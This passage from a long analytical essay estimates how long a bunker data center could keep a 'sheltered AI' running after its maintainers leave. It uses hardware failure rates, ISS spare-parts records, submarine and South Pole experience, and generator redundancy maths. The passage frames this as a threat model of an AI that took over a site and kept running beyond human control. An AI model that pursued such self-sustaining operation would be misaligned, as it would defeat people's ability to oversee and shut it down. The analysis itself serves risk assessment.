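where s is the time needed to save a checkpoint and R is the rate of failures. If saving takes five minutes and failures come every 15 days, the best interval is about eight hours. The job then spends around 2 percent of its time saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. But it can restart only if there is a spare cartridge or if the software can fit the job onto 199.

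Running a finished model is much less vulnerable to hardware failures, because a single copy usually needs only a few machines and a site can run many independent copies. Suppose the site starts with 50 copies, each needing four cartridges. After five years, about 110 cartridges will still work, enough for 27 copies if the software can regroup them. If each copy is instead tied to its own four cartridges, it stops when any one of them fails, and only about five copies will be left.

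A sheltered AI could therefore keep running on a shrinking set of computers, more slowly or with fewer copies. It would have more trouble training a successor. The table uses the survival formula and a constant failure rate to show how quickly the set would shrink if nobody replaced anything.

| Failure rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick capsule, 0.33% a year | 99.7% | 98% | 97% |
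| Natick land group, 2.8% a year | 97% | 87% | 75% |
| Turyshev's assumption, 12% a year | 89% | 55% | 30% |

The last row is probably the best match for AI hardware but also the least certain, because Turyshev chose the rate for planning a spacecraft and did not measure it. A spacecraft's hardware also has to survive a launch and years of radiation in orbit. The ten-year figures in every row are doubtful because old machines wear out.

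All three rows also leave out common-cause failures. Turyshev's examples include a bad software update, contaminated coolant and a defect in one production batch. A site that nobody updates avoids bad updates, but it would keep its existing software faults unless the AI could correct them. A failed network switch can also cut off several healthy cartridges at once.

### How much repair work a megawatt needs

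Turyshev's model also gives a rough estimate of the repair work at a site like the reference site. It includes 70.2 unplanned interventions per megawatt-year to deal with permanent failures and worn-out parts that software can't fix. Turyshev calls the underlying numbers "design allocations, not flight statistics." The right-hand column below applies these numbers to a bunker.

| Equipment | Unplanned interventions a year | At a bunker that nobody repairs |
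|---|---|---|
| Processor cartridges | 24 | The AI runs fewer copies |
| Storage | 21 | No data is lost if other drives hold copies |
| Network switches and transceivers | 13.2 | Traffic takes other routes while any remain |
| Power converters, distribution units and batteries | 4.6 | Needs a working spare already connected |
| Pumps, valves and cooling controls | 3.4 | Needs a working spare already connected |
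| Solar panels, radiators, propulsion and flight electronics | 2.4 | Mostly absent |
| Communications terminals and maintenance robots | 1.6 | Depends on the site |

More than four-fifths of the failures are in computing, storage and network equipment, and the site can usually keep running with less of it. Only eight failures a year affect the main power and cooling equipment.

Turyshev adds 323 to 349 planned replacements per megawatt-year. About 260 of these are processors, storage and network parts, replaced every four to seven years largely because newer ones do more work for the same power. A site that only needed to keep running could skip them. It could also put off replacing batteries, due every six years, and pumps, valves and power converters, due every ten. That delay would hardly matter over a few months, but over a decade it would make breakdowns more common.

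The unplanned work would take a robot between 87 and 172 hours a year, not counting travel, waiting or failed attempts. For a technician working at the same pace, that would be less than a tenth of a full-time job. Turyshev's cartridges have latches and connectors built for machines to handle, so work on ordinary racks could take a robot much longer. Most of the computer repairs could wait weeks. The reference site needs mechanics on duty day and night mainly because of its power and cooling.

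Cooling failures require the fastest response. Turyshev calculates that a 25 kg cartridge running at 5 kW heats up by about 0.4 °C a second once its coolant stops flowing. If it can safely get 25 °C hotter, it has about a minute before it overheats. Automatic hardware therefore has to cut its power within seconds, before software has time to move the work elsewhere. If a pump shared by every cartridge failed, an AI running on them would shut down unless a second pump started almost immediately.

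Turyshev's figures are for an orbital data center, which gets its electricity from solar panels, so they leave out generators, the machines that would need the most attention in a bunker cut off from the grid. An emergency diesel generator with a mean time to failure of 1,100 hours would break down about eight times in a year of continuous running, as often as all the power and cooling equipment in the middle rows of the table combined.

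## What does the International Space Station show about repair work and spare parts?

A site's computers can run for months without anyone touching them, but its pumps, valves and power equipment need repairs and the right spare parts. The best public record of such work comes from the International Space Station. People have lived there since 2000, in a sealed facility that generates its own power, recycles its air and water, and radiates its heat into space. It weighs about 420 tonnes and has as much pressurized volume as a Boeing 747, according to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024).

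Every spare part has to go up on a rocket, and repairs take astronauts' time away from research, so NASA tracks spare parts and repair time closely. It spent about $1 billion a year operating and maintaining the station's systems between 2019 and 2023.

### How much time repairs take

NASA keeps one log of what each crew member does all day and another of which parts failed and what the crew did about them. Neither log is enough on its own, because the repair log often leaves out preparation and clearing up, and the task descriptions in the activity log have no standard wording. According to NASA, an analyst named Chase Lynch matched the two by working through more than 4,000 spreadsheets going back to 2012.

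When the station was new, NASA estimated that running and maintaining it took the equivalent of two and a half people, which left a crew of three about 20 working hours a week for research. The work depends much more on the size of the station than on the number of people aboard. Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* predicted that a seventh crew member would add little maintenance work, so nearly all of that person's working time could go to science.

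Planners have tended to underestimate how much maintenance is needed. Russell and Klaus (2007), in *Maintenance, reliability and policies for orbital space station life support systems*, examined records going back to Skylab, NASA's station of the 1970s, because underestimates of maintenance time appeared to have reduced the time for productive work. Repairs are particularly hard to schedule. Stromgren, Escobar and colleagues, in *Predicting Crew Time Allocations for Lunar Orbital Missions*, left out records from before the last space shuttle flight in July 2011. Visiting shuttle crews had done many of the upkeep jobs in those years, so the records would make the station look easier to maintain than it was.

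The matched logs also help NASA plan for places that will often be empty. Stromgren, Lynch and colleagues used them in *Assessment of Crew Time for Maintenance and Repair Activities* to project the repairs for a proposed lunar habitat that two astronauts would visit for 28 days each year. They projected that the astronauts would together spend just over 24 hours on unplanned repairs, or about three working days for one person. The projection counts wear from the months when the habitat is empty as well as from the visit.

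Three days of repairs is not much, but a fault could occur ten months before anyone arrives, and the habitat would have to survive until then with the part still broken. A bunker without maintainers would have the same problem, with no visit scheduled.

### Three people instead of seven

The station usually has a crew of seven. On 15 January 2026, four of them returned to Earth early because one had a medical problem, leaving NASA's Chris Williams and the Russian cosmonauts Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergey Mikaev. NASASpaceflight's *Crew-11 lands after medical situation forces early return* (2026) reports that the departing astronauts continued experiments and maintenance between preparations to leave.

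The clearest loss was a spacewalk to prepare the outside of the station for new solar arrays. NASA had already cancelled it when the medical problem arose, and it stayed on hold with only three people aboard. According to Newser, officials said the delay did not threaten the existing power supply. NPR (2026) reported that the smaller crew would also do fewer experiments and less maintenance.

Most other work was expected to continue. A senior NASA official said the three could run the station's normal systems and continue normal research. Central Florida Public Media's *Space station crew prepares for NASA’s first medical evacuation* (2026) reported that Kud-Sverchkov, who was taking command, promised to perform all the scientific and maintenance tasks. Both were describing plans, and neither said how many jobs the crew would postpone.

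The replacements were due to launch no earlier than 15 February, so NASA was planning for a gap of at least a month. A crew can put off upgrades and some preventive work for that long without much harm. NASA had prepared for a similar shortage before. In 2019 its inspector general warned in *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* that the American-run part of the station might soon have one astronaut instead of three, who would have time for little besides operations and maintenance.

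In both cases, the plan was to cut research first and keep enough people to maintain the equipment. Neither case is evidence about an uncrewed station, because the International Space Station has had a crew continuously for more than 25 years.

### The urine processor

The station recovers drinking water from urine by distilling it. NASA started up the urine processor in November 2008, and within about a year its distillation unit had failed for a reason that ground tests had missed. Astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, and some of the calcium ends up in their urine. The calcium combined with sulfate from the acid NASA used to preserve the urine, forming crystals that clogged the machine.

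NASA responded by recovering less water from each batch and later switched to a different acid. This was a common-cause failure. Fitting an identical distillation unit would not have solved the problem because the same crystals would have formed in it.

In the same processor, the pump that moves urine from a storage tank to the distillation unit caused trouble for longer. Owens and de Weck (2018) report in *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability* that it had failed nine times by February 2018, each time before reaching its predicted mean time to failure. The first pump lasted less than 12 percent of the predicted time.

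That first failure could have been bad luck, since a pump would have had about a 15 percent chance of failing that early even if the prediction had been right. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for nine early failures in a row, because the chance that nine pumps would all fail before reaching their average life is under 2 percent. NASA eventually raised its estimate of the failure rate to 7.8 times the original figure.

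Even after years of experience, the station has run short of spare parts. In June 2024 its urine processor needed a new pump and there was none in orbit, so the crew had to store urine until one arrived later that month. A similar delay would be far more serious if a bunker's last cooling pump failed, because the computers could overheat within minutes.

### How many spares are enough?

If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a stock of spares will last until the next delivery:

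P = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + m³/3! + … + mⁿ/n!)

where m is the number of failures expected before the delivery, n is the number of spares and e is about 2.718. An exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

If a site averages two failures of a certain pump between deliveries, two spares would be enough only 68 percent of the time, while six would be enough 99.5 percent of the time.

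A site also needs enough of every other critical part. To find the chance that no stock runs out, Owens and de Weck multiply the chances for the individual parts together. If there are 100 types of part and each stock has a 99 percent chance of being enough, the chance that they all are is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

The table shows how many spares it takes to do better, if two failures are expected for each type.

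| Spares of each type | Chance that one type is enough | Chance that all 100 types are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 63% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 9 | 99.995% | 99.5% |

A site that wanted 99.5 percent confidence overall would need 900 spares, although it would expect to use only about 200 of them.

Stocking spares for parts that rarely fail is even more wasteful. Suppose each of the 100 types has only a 2 percent chance of failing before the next delivery. There would be about two failures on average, but nobody would know in advance which parts would fail. Storing one spare of each type would give the site a 98 percent chance of having every spare it needed, and about 98 of the 100 would go unused.

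Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues, in *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions*, report an estimate that over 95 percent of the International Space Station's spares will never be used, not counting parts for planned maintenance. They explain that the size of the stock depends much more on how many parts could fail than on how many probably will. Making the parts more reliable therefore saves less storage than one might expect.

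A diesel generator is at the other extreme and breaks down about eight times in a year of continuous running. If one kind of repair kit could fix every breakdown, the site would need 15 kits to be 99 percent confident of having enough for the year. Real breakdowns involve different parts, so the store would have to be larger.

All these calculations depend on knowing the failure rate. If the pump in the first example failed 7.8 times as often as its designers predicted, as the urine pump did, six spares would be enough only 0.5 percent of the time.

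### A heavier stock can be a worse one

NASA has put the station's stock of spares at about 13 tonnes in orbit and 18 tonnes on the ground, with around 3 tonnes more going up each year. The two stocks together weigh about 7 percent as much as the station. Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues point out in *The Threat of Uncertainty* that spacecraft on their way to Mars could not use this system, because nobody could send them a missing part.

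Owens and de Weck calculated what spares a crew would need to run the station's life-support equipment for 1,200 days without deliveries. They included 50 types of part from the equipment, which weighs 1.4 tonnes in total. For a 99.5 percent chance of having enough spares, the crew would need 9.7 tonnes of them, about seven times the weight of the equipment.

They then repeated the calculation using the failure rates engineers had predicted before the equipment flew. The stock grew to 14.3 tonnes, but the real chance that it would be enough fell to 93.2 percent. The crew would have carried nearly 50 percent more weight and run almost 14 times the risk of lacking a part they needed.

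The extra weight would not have helped because it was in the wrong parts, and one type of part can't replace another. Half of the 50 types turned out to be more reliable than predicted, and 18 percent less reliable. A supply based on the predictions would have had too many spares for the first group and too few for the second.

The wider station has also been more reliable than expected overall. By July 2023, more than 95 percent of its 619 replaceable parts had a mean time between failures at least as long as originally predicted, according to NASA OIG. A site with a similar record would still need spares for the few parts that fail more often than predicted.

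A bunker's owners would have some of the same problems. Diesel generators have long failure records, but a cooling system built for one site does not, and the owners might not discover its weak parts until it had run for years. An AI that took over the site would inherit whatever spare parts they had stocked. It could use the site's repair records to better predict which parts would fail, but it could not add to the stock without a delivery or a way to make parts.

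Manufacturing parts on site would help with unexpected failures, because the same metal or plastic can become many parts. Owens and de Weck see this as a way to avoid guessing which spares to carry. But Cirillo and colleagues warn that the tools are complex and that manufacturing in space probably could not fix the most likely failures.

Resupply has weak points too. Some suppliers are cutting back or ending production because the station is due to close after 2030. In 2024 NASA OIG also found that both of NASA's American cargo spacecraft were flying on the same rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, so a fault that grounded the rocket would have stopped both suppliers. A bunker would have the same weakness if its two fuel companies used the same road.

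### Which of this work would a bunker have?

Much of the station's maintenance keeps its crew alive, and a site with nobody inside could do without that work and the spares for it. But the station runs on solar panels and has no diesel engines, so its repair hours can't be used to estimate those of a bunker cut off from the grid.

Weight is also much less of a problem on the ground. One lorry could carry ten tonnes of spares, and a bunker's owners could store several times as much as a spacecraft could carry. They could make up for some bad predictions by buying more of everything, as long as the parts did not deteriorate in storage.

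Controllers on the ground monitor the station's equipment around the clock and do much of the diagnosis, while the crew does the manual work. At a bunker, an AI could do much of the controllers' work itself, so it would need fewer experts inside.

The remaining people need more skill to replace smaller parts. The station's crew usually swaps a whole unit, such as a pump in its housing, because that is quick and easy to learn. Replacing only the broken component saves weight, and the station stocks individual circuit cards for some of its flight computers so that the crew can do this. However, finding the faulty component takes more testing. Cirillo and colleagues also report that soldering experiments in orbit were not fully successful, partly because the astronauts lacked the skill that technicians develop over years.

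## What limits submarines and Antarctic stations that go months without supplies?

Cargo ships visit the International Space Station several times a year. Ballistic-missile submarines and the American station at the South Pole go months without deliveries, so their crews have to fix whatever breaks with the parts and skills they already have.

Ballistic missile submarines hide at sea, ready to retaliate with nuclear missiles if their country is attacked. The US Navy's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines* (2025) lists a crew of 159 for the Ohio class. On average, one of these submarines spends 77 days at sea and then 35 days in port for maintenance, with two crews taking turns. Three wide hatches let sailors quickly load supplies and swap whole machinery components. Major overhauls are 15 or more years apart.

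### Making air and water at sea

A submarine's nuclear reactor produces enough electricity to make oxygen from water. Electrolysis splits water into oxygen, which the crew breathes, and hydrogen, which the submarine discharges into the sea. The Submarine Force Museum's *How Do Submariners Breathe Underwater* (2022) gives the electric current as 350 to 1,050 amperes. At 1,050 amperes, one cell makes about 7.5 kg of oxygen a day. If each person needs 1.4 kg a day, the US Army's allowance for bunkers, 26 cells could supply a crew of 140. At around 2 volts per cell, the cells would use only about 55 kW.

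Many submarine scrubbers use monoethanolamine, a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated. The liquid can be reused, so the crew doesn't need a new canister of chemicals for every few hours of breathing. Even so, *Seasonal influence over serum and urine metabolic markers in submariners*, a medical study, puts carbon dioxide aboard at 0.6 to 0.9 percent, which is 20 to 30 times a normal outdoor level of 0.03 percent.

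All this equipment needs maintenance. *Atmosphere Control Systems in Nuclear Submarines*, a 1983 paper by the British naval engineers Plaskitt and Adams, describes the Royal Navy's original oxygen generator as successful but complex, costly and potentially hazardous. The generator ran at 124 times atmospheric pressure and contained a caustic solution. A simpler design was expected to need a fifth as much maintenance.

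A test version of the new oxygen generator ran for 3,100 hours with little trouble, except for a small water leak that suddenly worsened after 2,400 hours, or 100 days. Tightening the bolts did not stop it. Engineers took apart the stack of 58 cells and found that corrosion had made pinholes in two. The submarine version had two independent generators on one base, and sailors could replace faulty units whole. Making oxygen on board means the submarine doesn't have to carry it, but the crew has another machine to maintain.

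Submarines get fresh water by distilling seawater. Some can make 38,000 to 150,000 litres a day, mainly to cool electronics and supply the crew, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Submarines Work*. At 50 litres each, 140 people would use only 7,000 litres a day.

### Patrols of more than 200 days

A submarine with assured power, air and water could in theory stay on patrol for years, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Vengeance*. The submarine of that name entered service in 1999 and did not go in for refuelling until 2012. That refit took 40 months because workers also updated its electronics and machinery.

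British patrols have become much longer in recent years. The Royal Navy has four of these submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, so when repairs delay one, another has to stay out longer. Kefford wrote in March 2025 that patrols routinely lasted more than five months, instead of the normal three. A 204-day patrol ended that month, and Army Recognition's *Royal British Navy's 203-day nuclear submarine patrol signals longer and riskier rotations* reported another long one that ended in October. The record rose to 205 days in April 2026, according to Forces News' *Record-breakers*.

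HMS *Vengeance* broke the record for the longest patrol in November 2026, returning after 217 days with a crew of about 140. *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) describes a hull covered in algae and dripping rust. Many of the tiles that absorb sonar had come off, and the metal underneath had corroded. The crew could not have cleaned or repaired the hull while it was submerged. The patrol ran at least a week longer than planned because the submarine due to take over had to turn back with a fault.

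On a nuclear submarine, food runs short long before reactor fuel does. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites reports that the submarine's designers allowed space for three to four months' food. In Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?*, Zane Utley, a former chef on *Vengeance*, said the freezer holds enough for 90 days. Making that last for a 217-day patrol would mean eating about two-fifths of normal rations, so *Vengeance* must have carried much more food than the freezer holds or taken some on during the patrol.

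Submarines are difficult to resupply at sea. According to an opinion piece in the UK Defence Journal, the crew would have to open a hatch, which risks flooding in anything but calm, sheltered water, and stopping for supplies would compromise a patrol meant to stay hidden. Fresh produce lasts only two to three weeks. Compact, vacuum-packed meals could double the amount of food a submarine carries, according to the same article.

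On one Royal Navy nuclear submarine's patrol of about six months, a planned resupply did not happen. Evans (2024), in *Crew members on Royal Navy nuclear submarine left with 'low supplies'*, relays an unnamed source's account to The Sun. The crew handed in their sweets to share, and off-duty sailors were told to sleep to save energy. Medical staff worried that someone would fall asleep during a critical task and cause deaths. The Navy responded that it had robust procedures to keep crews safe. If this single anonymous account is right, the food shortage had begun to affect the running of the submarine.

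Long patrols also make it harder to crew and maintain submarines for later ones. UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* reports that experienced submariners leave after record deployments, taking years of knowledge with them, and that unplanned defects become more common as the submarines age. HMS *Vanguard*'s refuelling and deep maintenance overran by four years, which delayed work on another submarine and put more pressure on the rest. A commentator for Forces News warned that the Navy might run short of people willing to go on patrol even while it still had submarines to send.

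### Winter at the South Pole

The Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station runs on diesel generators, like a bunker cut off from the grid, and has no reactor. Crews have kept it going through every winter since 1957. Reach the World's *13 Months at the Bottom of the World* reports that no flights leave between late February and October. Pilots have made a few emergency medical flights in midwinter, but the crew can't count on one.

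Forty-two people spent the winter of 2020 at the South Pole, and only ten of them worked on science projects (Makino, 2025, *IceCube Winter Overs*). The other 32 included the mechanics, electricians, plumbers, cooks and medical staff who kept the station habitable. Everyone who winters there also joins a medical or fire team, since nobody else could come to help.

Fuel arrives in summer by aircraft and by tractor convoys that cross the ice. The station's main tanks hold around 1.7 million litres. If the generators averaged 650 kW over eight months, they would burn

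650 kW × 24 h × 240 days × 0.27 l/kWh ≈ 1 million litres

The rest would cover vehicles and a late start to the summer flights. A bunker the size of the reference site would need twice as much for the same period.

The station has three large generators, one of which can normally carry the load, and a smaller one for peak demand. An ordinary emergency diesel with a mean time to failure of 1,100 hours would have about a 0.5 percent chance of running for eight months (5,760 hours) without repairs, and it would be due for 11 to 23 oil changes in that time. The station gets through the winter because it has spare engines and mechanics to work on them. A separate emergency power plant provides some protection if a fire destroys the main one.

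### Two people and a server room

One experiment at the South Pole is close to being an isolated data center. The IceCube Neutrino Observatory looks for neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, using 5,160 light sensors frozen into the ice on 86 cables. Nobody can reach the sensors to repair them. Their signals go to a small building on the surface, the IceCube Laboratory, which in 2009 had 130 servers and 250 hard disks and used about 50 kW. IceCube's *Operating a Data Center at the South Pole* (2009) lists static electricity from the dry air, unstable power, cooling and planning for spares among the main difficulties. Fans cool the servers with outside air, but at −70 °C that air has to be mixed with warmer air before it reaches them.

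Two people look after all this through the winter. IceCube hires and trains a new pair every year, and they stay about 13 months, long enough to overlap with the pairs before and after them. Makino, who did the job in 2020, trained at the project's base in Madison, Wisconsin, learning to repair servers and operate the detector. Engineers there keep a smaller copy of the system for testing changes. When a satellite is in view, the pair can get help from specialists in the north. The rest of the time they have more limited contact and do most of the work themselves.

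Software deals with many faults before either of them gets involved. *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2016) describes a program that starts a new recording run every eight hours. If a run fails, the program tries again. If some sensors don't respond, it starts the run without them. It pages the pair if the problem is serious. They can fix many software faults from the station, but a hardware fault may mean going out to the laboratory in the dark.

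Most of the faults are ordinary. *Week 32 at the Pole*, from WIPAC, the University of Wisconsin center that runs IceCube, describes two trips the pair made in one week, first a planned one to replace a hard drive, then another to change a computer card after the year's first emergency call. WIPAC's *Week 16 at the Pole* mentions a failed power supply in a "relatively quiet week". *Week 2*, a blog from the German research center SFB 1258, describes a server with a processor fault that restarted itself and crashed the system that filters IceCube's data. Staff moved the work to another server and restarted the system.

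IceCube records data more than 99 percent of the time, and it records usable data with the full detector 97 to 98 percent of the time. Failed runs account for about 0.2 percentage points of the loss. Another point comes from running with part of the detector switched off, often for repairs, and about one more from maintenance, testing and very short runs. Planned work and repairs therefore reduce usable full-detector time more than failed runs do, although there would probably be more failures without them.

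John Kelley of IceCube told SpaceRef that the high uptime also depended on summer maintenance, when more staff and new parts can reach the Pole. In winter, the two workers rely on the station's other staff for electricity. Backup batteries can run the detector for only about 15 minutes, so a power plant failure could stop the experiment even if the pair kept every server working.

If the pair left and the power stayed on, the detector would probably decline slowly. At the 2.8 percent annual failure rate of Microsoft's servers on land, two or three of 130 servers would fail over eight months. Each computer that reads the sensors handles one cable, so losing one would leave 85 of the 86 cables working. A fault in a shared network switch or in the cooling could do much more damage.

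### The fire at Vostok

Early on 12 April 1982, at the start of winter, fire broke out in the generator building at Vostok, a Soviet station on the high Antarctic plateau. It killed a mechanic, Aleksei Karpenko, and destroyed both the working generators and the reserve ones, which stood in the same building. The 20 survivors had no heating, light or radio, and it was below −60 °C outside. Aircraft could not land there in such cold, and the nearest help by land was at Mirny, a coastal station about 1,400 km away.

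The crew's main stock of diesel had survived. They made stoves out of gas cylinders, burned the diesel in them and moved into a small part of the station. They got a small old generator running, which restored radio contact. They lived like this for about eight months and continued some of their scientific work, until a tractor convoy from Mirny brought a new power plant.

The fire at Vostok was a common-cause failure that extra generators in the same building would not have prevented. When a fire destroyed Cheyenne Mountain's power plant in 1976, the crew could switch to an outside power line, but Vostok had none. The men at Vostok survived because they needed heat but not electricity. A stove that burns one litre of diesel an hour gives off up to 10 kW, enough to keep a small, crowded room above freezing. The same stove and fuel would have been useless to an AI, because computers need electricity.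 One small generator could have kept a few servers running, if somebody had been there to find, repair and connect it.

### Which limits come from having a crew

In all these places, people with several skills did work that would be divided among specialists elsewhere. The two IceCube workers repair servers, write software, and either fight fires or help the medical team. At Vostok, the survivors had to build their own heating.

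The crews also started each period of isolation with equipment that others had just overhauled, and they knew roughly when the next overhaul would come. A submarine gets weeks of work in port, and the South Pole station gets a summer of deliveries and repairs. A sheltered AI might be cut off at any point in its maintenance cycle, perhaps with a generator in pieces or a worn pump awaiting replacement. The records from submarines and polar stations would then be too optimistic a guide, even if the AI had a crew.

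A site without people would not need food or breathable air, and nobody would become exhausted, fall ill or resign. But food limits submarines mainly because they have so little room for it. If a bunker had ten maintainers who each needed 2 kg of packaged food a day, a year's supply would weigh 7.3 tonnes, which is less than one lorryload. The reference site would burn around 2,600 tonnes of diesel in the same year, so removing the maintainers would save an AI almost nothing in supplies.

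Fuel and wear would still limit a site without a crew. A reactor would remove the need for fuel deliveries for years, but it wouldn't prevent wear. The submarine *Vengeance* came home rusting after seven months, even though its reactor worked and 140 people were aboard to maintain the vessel.

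## How long would a site last if everyone left?

Suppose the grid is down, the reference site's maintainers leave, and nobody replaces them. The sheltered AI can still operate every switch, valve and pump that has a motor, but it cannot change a filter or tighten a bolt. The site runs until the first essential system breaks or runs out of supplies.

### The weakest link

The site needs power, cooling, controls and dry floors all at once. Engineers say that such systems are in series. If they fail independently, the chance that the site is still running is the product of the chances for each system:

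R(site) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The Department of the Army calls this the "weakest link" configuration, because a site can never be more reliable than its least reliable essential part. If every part has a constant failure rate, the rates add up:

1/MTTF(site) = 1/MTTF₁ + 1/MTTF₂ + … + 1/MTTFₙ

An emergency generator with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,100 hours fails about eight times in a year of continuous running. The rest of the plant is far more reliable. Typical failure rates for maintained equipment are 0.25 a year for a small control system, 0.12 for a chiller, 0.03 for a cooling tower, and about 0.01 each for a pair of pumps and a set of switchgear. These add up to 0.42 failures a year, or one every 2.4 years.

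With the generator included, the first failure comes after 44 days on average, compared with 46 for the generator alone. Better chillers and controls would therefore add about two days at most, unless the site also had a more reliable power supply.

### Two generators, with and without repair

Suppose two generators run side by side and either can carry the whole load. While both are running, failures come twice as often as with one, so the first arrives after an average of 1,100 / 2 = 550 hours. With a constant failure rate, the survivor is as good as new and lasts another 1,100 hours on average. The total is

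550 + 1,100 = 1,650 hours

or 69 days. Doubling the number of machines has added only half as much running time again.

Now suppose a mechanic starts work on each failed generator and takes 37.3 hours on average, the figure in the US Army's records. Each failure begins a race between the mechanic and the surviving generator. If repair times also vary at random around their mean, the chance that the survivor fails first is

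37.3 / (1,100 + 37.3) = 3.3 percent

or once in about 30.5 races. Each round consists of 550 hours until a generator fails, and then 36 hours on average until either the repair is finished or the other machine fails too. The average time before both are down is therefore

30.5 × (550 + 36) ≈ 17,900 hours

or just over two years. The same result in general form is

T = 1.5 × MTTF + MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

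where MTTR is the mean time to repair. The first term is the 1,650 hours that the pair would last anyway, and the second is what the mechanic adds.

That second term shrinks quickly if spare parts are slow to arrive.

| Average time to repair a generator | Average time until both are down |
|---|---|
| 37.3 hours | 745 days |
| One week | 219 days |
| 30 days | 104 days |
| Never | 69 days |

A site that ran out of parts could lose most of the benefit of having mechanics, even while they were still there. Support contracts can also fail, because some limit the situations and time frames in which repair staff will respond to emergencies, as Marqusee and Stringer note.

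Two generators sharing the load would also each run at 30 to 40 percent of their rating, too low for the Army's loading rule. Designers would more likely run one and keep the other in reserve. With the same mechanic, that raises the average to nearly four years if the reserve machine always starts, or about three years if it fails to start one time in a hundred. The Department of the Army counts the equipment that detects the failure and switches the machines over as an additional source of failures.

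### What ten generators can do

How long ten generators can keep a site running depends heavily on how the site uses them. Marqusee and Stringer describe ten critical buildings, each with its own generator. If all ten buildings have to stay powered, the site fails when the first generator does, which happens after an average of 110 hours, or under five days.

If the ten generators instead run together on one network, and any one of them is enough, the average time until the last one fails is

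1,100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 3,220 hours

or 134 days. The tenth machine adds less than five days, because all ten wear out at the same time. If the site runs them one after another, and each starts perfectly when its turn comes, they last 10 × 1,100 = 11,000 hours, or 458 days.

Two generators with a mechanic to repair them last an average of 745 days. Without repair, a site would need 17 generators used in turn, or about six million running together, to last as long.

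Averages don't show how likely the site is to still have power after a given time, which matters for planning. The next table gives that chance, counting only failures while running.

| Generators | Average | 180 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46 days | 2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Two together, no repair | 69 days | 4% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| Ten together, no repair | 134 days | 18% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
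| Ten in turn, no repair | 458 days | 99% | 72% | 4% |
| Two together, repaired in 37.3 hours | 745 days | 79% | 61% | 38% |

For the first year, a site is less likely to lose power with ten generators used in turn than with two and a mechanic, because one of the pair might fail at any time while the other is being repaired. After that, the ten start to run out, while the repaired pair is as reliable as it was at the start. The pair's figures also count only the time to the first blackout. A mechanic could get a generator running again afterwards, but an empty site would have no one to restore power after its last generator failed.

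Connecting generators to a shared network lets a working generator cover for a broken one. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* (2021) estimates that networked diesel generators have at least a 93 percent chance of powering every building on a campus for two weeks, compared with at most 20 percent for generators tied to individual buildings. But every building then depends on the network, and the paper lists the network's cables and cybersecurity among the weak points.

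### When one cause stops them all

So far we have assumed that the generators fail independently. The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a generator's failures whose cause also disables all the others.

Take a β of 5 percent. One failure in 20 then stops every generator, however many there are. The average time until that happens is

MTTF / β = 1,100 / 0.05 = 22,000 hours

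or about two and a half years. No number of extra generators can push the average past that point. A hundred of them used in turn would last 12.6 years if they failed independently, but only 2.5 years with a β of 5 percent.

| β | Two together, with repair | Ten in turn, no repair | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 745 days | 458 days | None |
| 1% | 651 days | 438 days | 12.6 years |
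| 5% | 434 days | 368 days | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 305 days | 299 days | 458 days |

At the reference site, the most likely common causes of engine failure are problems in the systems the engines share. Bad fuel in a shared tank would stop each engine when its turn came to run. A fault in the controller that divides the load could trip all the running engines and then prevent the others from starting. If all the engines draw cooling water from one basin, a blocked strainer would overheat them all.

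Nuclear plants have the best records of backup generators failing from a common cause because they have to report these events. The ICDE Project's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* covers 224 events from 1977 to 2012, drawn from an international database. *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights* (2003) reports that most of the American events since 1985 that disabled a whole group of diesels began in instruments and controls. The part at fault was different every time, so stocking a spare of whatever failed last would not have prevented the next failure.

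Recent estimates of β for these diesels are low. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, studied pairs of generators at American nuclear plants and estimated that between 0.6 and 1.6 percent of failures while running affect both machines, depending on the assumed testing schedule. The estimate rests on only three recorded common-cause events, against about 178 independent failures. Poor maintenance caused one of the three events, a manufacturing error caused another, and a fault inside the machines caused the third.

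Common-cause failures of all kinds of nuclear plant equipment have also become rarer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 33 a year in American plants between 1997 and 2001, and about three a year between 2017 and 2020.

An empty bunker would probably do worse than a nuclear plant. When one diesel at a plant turns out to be faulty, the rules that Degonish cites give the staff 24 hours to make sure the other one still works. They can then fix a shared defect before it stops both. *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights* found that shared defects most often came to light through testing. An AI could test each engine by starting it, but it could not clean a tank or replace a batch of bad injectors.

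Ma and colleagues found that failures due to heat, smoke, debris and similar conditions are two to three times as likely as the average failure to affect several components. If a bunker's ventilation broke down, all its machines would be exposed to the same hot air. But an empty site has no technicians who could make the same mistake on every engine. The estimates below use a β of 5 percent, which is a guess at a plausible middle value.

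A builder could lower β by giving each generator its own tank, controller and cooling loop, and by buying different makes. Mixing makes would require a larger variety of spare parts, but this doesn't matter at a site where nobody is left to fit them.

### Three versions of the reference site

Each of these versions keeps its air intakes open, since diesels can't run with them shut.

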